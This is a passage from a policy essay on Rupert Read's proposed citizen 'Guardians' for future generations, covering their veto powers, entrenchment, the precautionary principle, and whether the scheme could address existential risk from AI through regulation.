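Jones and colleagues are generalising from one informal veto when they write that institutions with veto powers didn't last long. No country in their survey had tried what Read proposes. One could argue that politicians who wouldn't tolerate a watchdog would never tolerate something stronger. Zlinszky drew the opposite lesson, that protecting future people takes a new player with powers equal to the task, and he thought a veto "would suffice".

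Hungary's experience suggests that a veto does little to protect an institution. The Constitutional Court could strike down laws, yet the same government had already narrowed its jurisdiction in 2010. Having few powers doesn't protect one either, as the fate of the Sustainable Development Commission shows. It could only advise and had no basis in statute, so ministers could abolish it easily. Cross-party support and a firm legal footing seem to matter at least as much as modest powers, though there are too few cases to separate their effects.

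Wales had both. Jones and colleagues describe the commissioner's recommendations as binding, but the Act lets a public body depart from them if it has a good reason. The Institute of Development Studies credits the commissioner with preventing a major road. The commissioner did oppose the road, a new stretch of the M4 near Newport, but the first minister cancelled it in 2019, citing its cost as well as the environment. This is a respectable record for an adviser and suggests that Read was too quick to dismiss weaker bodies, but it doesn't show that an adviser could stop a government determined to build.

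Jones and colleagues admit that the bodies politicians tolerate may be too weak to do the job. They chose small steps anyway:

- an all-party parliamentary group on future generations, which MPs and peers set up in October 2017
- a duty to describe the long-term risks of each government bill in its explanatory notes
- an expert panel to advise the government
- rights for future generations in any British Bill of Rights
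- eventually, a parliamentary committee to scrutinise bills

Read had already rejected this sort of caution. He points out that the campaigners behind the Genocide Convention demanded their maximum goal and got it, rather than settling for an ombudsman for victims of genocide. The comparison is unfortunate because the convention created no body with the power to stop a government, and it didn't prevent the genocide in Rwanda. Its history shows that campaigners can win an ambitious promise, but Read needs governments to hand over power.

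### Could they veto their own abolition?

Bartlet cites the rule that Parliament cannot bind its successors, and Jones and colleagues note that Parliament can repeal any statute. On the traditional view, then, a later Parliament could abolish the Guardians by an ordinary Act, even if the Guardians objected.

But the founding law might change what counts as an Act. If a bill needed the Guardians' consent to become law, one passed without it might not be an Act. In a 2005 case about the Parliament Acts, Baroness Hale suggested that if Parliament can make some laws easier to pass, it may also be able to make others harder to pass. Read's early idea that the Guardians' approval should replace the royal assent would strengthen this argument, because the old way of making laws would no longer exist. No British court has settled the question.

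Even if the Guardians won in court, a hostile government might not need a bill to abolish them. The Knesset got rid of its commission by failing to appoint anyone, and British ministers could refuse to hold the next draw or to pay the staff. To prevent this, the founding law would have to make the draw automatic and protect the budget.

Letting the Guardians decide their own future would be a mistake, however. They would be judges in their own cause, and voters who had come to reject them would have no lawful way to remove them, which is hard to reconcile with Read's condition that the scheme should give citizens more power. A better rule would let Parliament abolish the Guardians by passing the same bill twice, with a general election in between. The election would prevent a government from abolishing them in anger, while still giving voters a way to remove them if the public had really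 changed its mind.

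## Could the Guardians protect people from existential risks such as AI?

Read's 2012 report is about climate change, planning and nuclear waste, and never mentions AI. But much of his later work is about ruin, meaning harm so wide and permanent that no future gain can make up for it. Existential risks, which threaten human extinction or permanent, drastic damage to humanity's prospects, are the extreme case of ruin.

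The precautionary principle connects the Guardians to existential risks. Read assumes that the Guardians would follow it more often than governments do, and so would often find ecological arguments stronger than economic ones. He adds, "But I can't know this", and calls this uncertainty the beauty of the scheme, because people who disagree about the environment could all support it. He therefore leaves the principle out of the oath, and the Guardians would be free to ignore it.

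### Precaution and ruin

Two years later, Read helped to write a stricter version of the principle with Nassim Taleb, a former trader known for his books on rare, extreme events, and three others. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) argue that nobody should take an action suspected of risking severe harm to public health or the environment unless those who want to take it can show that it is nearly certain to be safe. Taleb and his co-authors would apply this rule only where harm could spread through a whole system and be irreversible, and would leave other risks to ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

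They illustrate the difference with nuclear power and genetically modified crops. A reactor accident can be terrible, but its effects are mostly local and engineers have studied them at length, so the authors would weigh the costs and benefits of small amounts of nuclear power, though they worry more about large amounts and about the waste. Modified crops can breed with wild plants and spread irreversibly, so the authors want severe limits on them.

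The case against modified crops is less convincing than the principle, because something could spread everywhere without ruining everything. Taleb and colleagues reply that scientists can tell whether a risk is systemic from how connected the system is, without knowing exactly what would go wrong. But somebody still has to decide which suspicions are serious. In *How to think responsibly about the climate crisis, via precautionary reasoning*, Read says the possibility of disaster must be real, not just logical. Twelve Guardians could easily disagree about which risks meet that standard.

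One of the two main reasons Taleb and colleagues give for treating ruin differently from other harms is that it lasts forever, so they count its harm as infinite. Any chance of ruin, however small, then outweighs any finite benefit. But almost every policy has some minute chance of contributing to ruin, so almost every policy would be infinitely bad and there would be no way to choose between them. They answer that some risks are practically zero, because the Earth has survived trillions of small natural variations over three billion years. That deals with their example of somebody scratching their nose, but it doesn't help us choose between two new technologies.

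Their better reason is that small risks add up when people keep taking them. Suppose the chance of ruin is *p* each year, independent of other years. The chance of ruin within *n* years is then 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a risk of 1% a year, the chance of ruin within a century is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Governments could truthfully say every year that ruin was very unlikely that year, even though it was more likely than not within the century.

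But the result depends on the risk staying at 1%. If it started at 1% and halved every year, the total risk would never exceed about 2%. So the calculation shows that people can't safely go on running a risk of ruin, but it doesn't show that they should never run one. It might be worth accepting a small danger for a few years to end a larger one.

### What if doing nothing is dangerous too?

Suppose scientists want to study a virus that could cause a catastrophic pandemic. Their work might produce a vaccine in time to prevent one, or a laboratory accident might start one. Permitting the research and banning it both risk ruin, so a rule against every such risk would forbid both.

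In his chapter on precautionary reasoning, Read replies with the example of someone who never leaves the house for fear of traffic. He says that person isn't being cautious, because a life without exercise has serious dangers of its own, and that people need to think about precaution "in the round". The University of East Anglia's summary of his position, *Are some risks just too big to take?*, adds that if there is an alternative with no risk of ruin, the people proposing an action must show that their action has no such risk either.

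Taleb and colleagues use similar reasoning against the claim that the world needs genetically modified crops to prevent famine. They compare it to urging poor people to play Russian roulette for money, since there are safer ways to reduce hunger. They point out that the United States was turning more than 40% of its maize into ethanol.

The condition keeps the principle from contradicting itself but makes it much weaker. In the virus example every option carries risk, so the burden of proof no longer settles the matter and somebody has to compare the two dangers. Read denies that this brings back cost-benefit analysis, because he thinks such decisions rest largely on values, rules of thumb and evidence that can't be quantified. A panel of citizens could make that kind of judgement, but they would be weighing risks against each other, which is less decisive than the approach promised in the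 2014 paper.

Taleb and colleagues also prefer removing the source of a danger to adding a new safeguard, because safeguards have side effects. Where ruin is possible, they call "obstructionism and policy inaction" important strategies. This closely matches the role of the Guardians, whose main power would be a veto. A veto works well when the danger comes from something a government is about to do.

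The veto works badly when a danger is already growing and somebody has to intervene. In *The precautionary principle under fire*, Read and O'Riordan say people were right to remove lead from petrol in the 1980s without waiting for conclusive evidence. They argue that a false alarm is usually a smaller mistake than a missed disaster. But oil companies were already adding lead legally, and removing it took new rules, which a veto over new bills could not have created.

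### What Read thinks about AI

Read was once fairly dismissive of the danger from intelligent machines. In *The Rise of the Robot*, an article for the *Ecologist*, he guessed that shortages of energy and raw materials would bring "Peak Robot" within about 20 years if things went well, or 50 if they went badly. He thought clever people worrying about a robot apocalypse would do better to worry about climate change or reckless genetic engineering.

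By 2024 Read was much more alarmed. On 24 September he gave an online keynote, *What is to be done?*, at the University of Vienna conference *AI and the Planet in Crisis*. In the abstract, he still finds it "very doubtful" that anyone will create a machine superintelligence, for philosophical and ecological reasons. He says that existing systems have less purpose of their own than an amoeba and no real grip on the physical world. But he thinks that "Stupid AI" could quite easily destroy humanity or massively diminish it.

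Read thinks AI would pose an existential risk mainly by making other crises worse, including disinformation, accidental nuclear war, financial collapse, dangerous synthetic biology and high energy use. He thinks people exaggerate the danger of AI consciously causing such crises and probably underrate the danger from those who gain money and power from AI. He calls it insane that AI is largely unregulated.

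Later progress has undercut his doubts about what AI can do. By late 2026, AI systems often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Many systems now act as agents on real computer networks, which gives them some ability to affect the world. The comparison with an amoeba is about purpose, but an AI system can carry out someone else's purpose, or cause an accident, without having a purpose of its own.

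Most of his case for regulation still holds, because it never depended on superintelligence. More capable systems could presumably speed up the crises on his list further. His own principle is also a reason to take superintelligence more seriously than he does. When people said that climate models were unreliable, he replied that this was a reason for more caution, since things might turn out worse than the models predicted. The uncertainty of his prediction about AI is a reason for caution too. Strong doubt that something will happen falls far short of the near-certainty of safety that he and Taleb demand, so by their standard the companies trying to build superintelligence should have to show that it would be safe.

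### Applying the veto to AI

Read's report contains no AI example, so applying his rules to AI is a matter of analysis, not his stated view. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 is a useful test case. Earlier data-protection rules largely barred organisations from making important decisions about people by computer alone, such as refusing them a loan. The Act allows most such decisions if the organisation tells the people affected and lets them ask for a human to review the decision. Stricter rules remain for sensitive information such as health records.

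If the Guardians had existed, enough members of the upper house could have flagged the bill, and the Guardians could have vetoed the clause on automated decisions. But a veto would probably have been outside their remit, because they would have struggled to show that the clause threatened the basic needs of future people. A wrongly refused loan mostly hurts somebody alive today, and a later Parliament can restore the old rule.

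The Lords had a different complaint about AI, which was that companies didn't have to disclose the copyrighted works they used to train their models. They repeatedly tried to add this duty to the bill but eventually gave way to the Commons. The Guardians couldn't have added it either. They might have threatened to block the whole bill until the government agreed, but the government could then have argued in the Supreme Court that copyright had nothing to do with anyone's basic needs.

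The more serious gap is that companies can do the riskiest work, such as training powerful models, without a bill in Parliament. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models, but by the end of 2025 the government had not introduced a bill. With no bill to vote on, the Guardians could not have used their veto against this inaction.

Once Britain had such rules, though, the veto could be very useful. AI companies have a lot of money to spend on lobbying, and a government worried about losing investment might want to weaken or repeal the rules a few years later. The Guardians could block that. Read refers only to "legislation", so the founding law would need to say that the veto also covers regulations, which ministers make under powers in existing Acts. Otherwise, a minister could weaken the rules without a bill.

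Local Guardians might have more direct influence over AI than the national ones. Data centres need planning permission, and Read would prefer local Guardians to have a veto over their councils' decisions. They could object to a data centre's demand for electricity and water, which fits his worry about energy use. But ministers can decide large planning applications themselves instead of leaving them to the council, and a company that is refused permission can build abroad.

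### Borders, distance and speed

The Guardians' power would stop at Britain's border, which is a problem for the whole scheme. Read says in an endnote that British Guardians could represent only the future people of Britain, and that other countries should set up their own. He cites the principle in international law that one state must not cause damage in another, but this would not extend the Guardians' power abroad. The limit matters for AI because American and Chinese companies build the most powerful models.

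This matters more for AI than for climate change. If Britain cuts its emissions, the world warms slightly less, whatever other countries do. But if an AI system could cause ruin everywhere, the safety of people in Britain would depend on the least careful developer in the world. Suppose ten developers each had an independent 1% chance of causing a global catastrophe in a given year. The combined risk would be about 9.6%. If the Guardians somehow stopped the only British developer, the risk would fall to about 8.6%, so people in Britain would still face most of it.

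Read would like Guardians in the European Union and perhaps the United Nations too. A treaty between the main AI powers would do far more than a British veto, but governments at Rio wouldn't even agree to create a UN official who could only advise.

Read expects the Guardians' concern to fade with distance in time. That could be a serious weakness in judging nuclear waste, but it is less of a problem for AI. An AI catastrophe might come within decades and kill people who are already alive, so the Guardians could want to prevent it without caring about the very distant future.

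The wording of the Guardians' oath would matter, however. The promise that nothing Britain does "prevents them from being" most plainly covers extinction, but it also invites the argument about abortion. Replacing it with a promise to help prevent human extinction would therefore be better than deleting it.

Whether the Guardians could keep up with AI is harder to judge. Guardians who began a seven-year term at the start of 2021 would have finished their training almost two years before ChatGPT was released, and would serve until the end of 2027. They could call new expert witnesses, but the advisers and habits they started with might be badly out of date.

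Delay by the Guardians does little harm when they are considering a bill to weaken safety rules, because the old rules stay in force while they deliberate, but it could do serious harm if the government urgently needed new powers to shut down a dangerous system. Emergency safety measures should probably get the light procedure that Read suggests for some bills, with a full review afterwards.

### Blocking laws or getting them started

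Effective Altruism Sweden, part of a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, ran a project on how to represent future generations in Swedish politics. After Savén and a co-author published an account of it, a reader asked about Read's proposal. The project's reply was that the right institution depends on the problem. A powerful institution has some appeal for environmental issues, where the right bills don't get through. For other global catastrophic risks, the difficulty is getting politicians to consider the issue at all, so a group of interested MPs, like the all-party group that Jones and colleagues favour, may be more useful.

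The distinction is helpful, but it supports a veto less than it seems to. A veto can stop bad bills, but if the trouble with climate policy is that good bills fail, it can only protect good laws that have already passed. Britain would then need a body that could make Parliament act. The closest Read's plan comes is the Guardians' optional power to initiate legislation, which wouldn't oblige Parliament to pass a bill.

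AI also no longer clearly belongs in the second group. Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety in 2023, and a governing party has promised legislation, so politicians have heard of the problem. The difficulty now looks more like the one with climate change, a danger that governments acknowledge but put off acting on. Somebody may still need to bring less familiar risks to politicians' attention. The Swedish project suggested a parliamentary Future Commission that would start by monitoring climate and development goals, which already had support, and might later put technological risks on the agenda.

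The Guardians could do something similar by writing a green paper on AI. Read and Taleb recommend barriers that stop a local failure from spreading, so the paper might propose that banks, hospitals and power companies should not all depend on the same AI model. Parliament could require this without anyone else's agreement, and the paper needn't try to control companies in California. The rule would be worth having even if Read is right about superintelligence.

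Read thinks the veto and the power to force reviews would "quite probably" be enough. For AI, the power to initiate laws looks more important than the veto, at least until there are good rules to defend. That power could be stronger than he suggests and still leave the final decision to elected politicians. Petitioners and experts could draft proposals, the Guardians could choose among them by majority vote, and Parliament would then have to vote publicly on the winning proposal within a year, though MPs could still reject it. This would partly meet Sutherland's objection to randomly chosen people writing laws, because the Guardians would be judging texts written by others.
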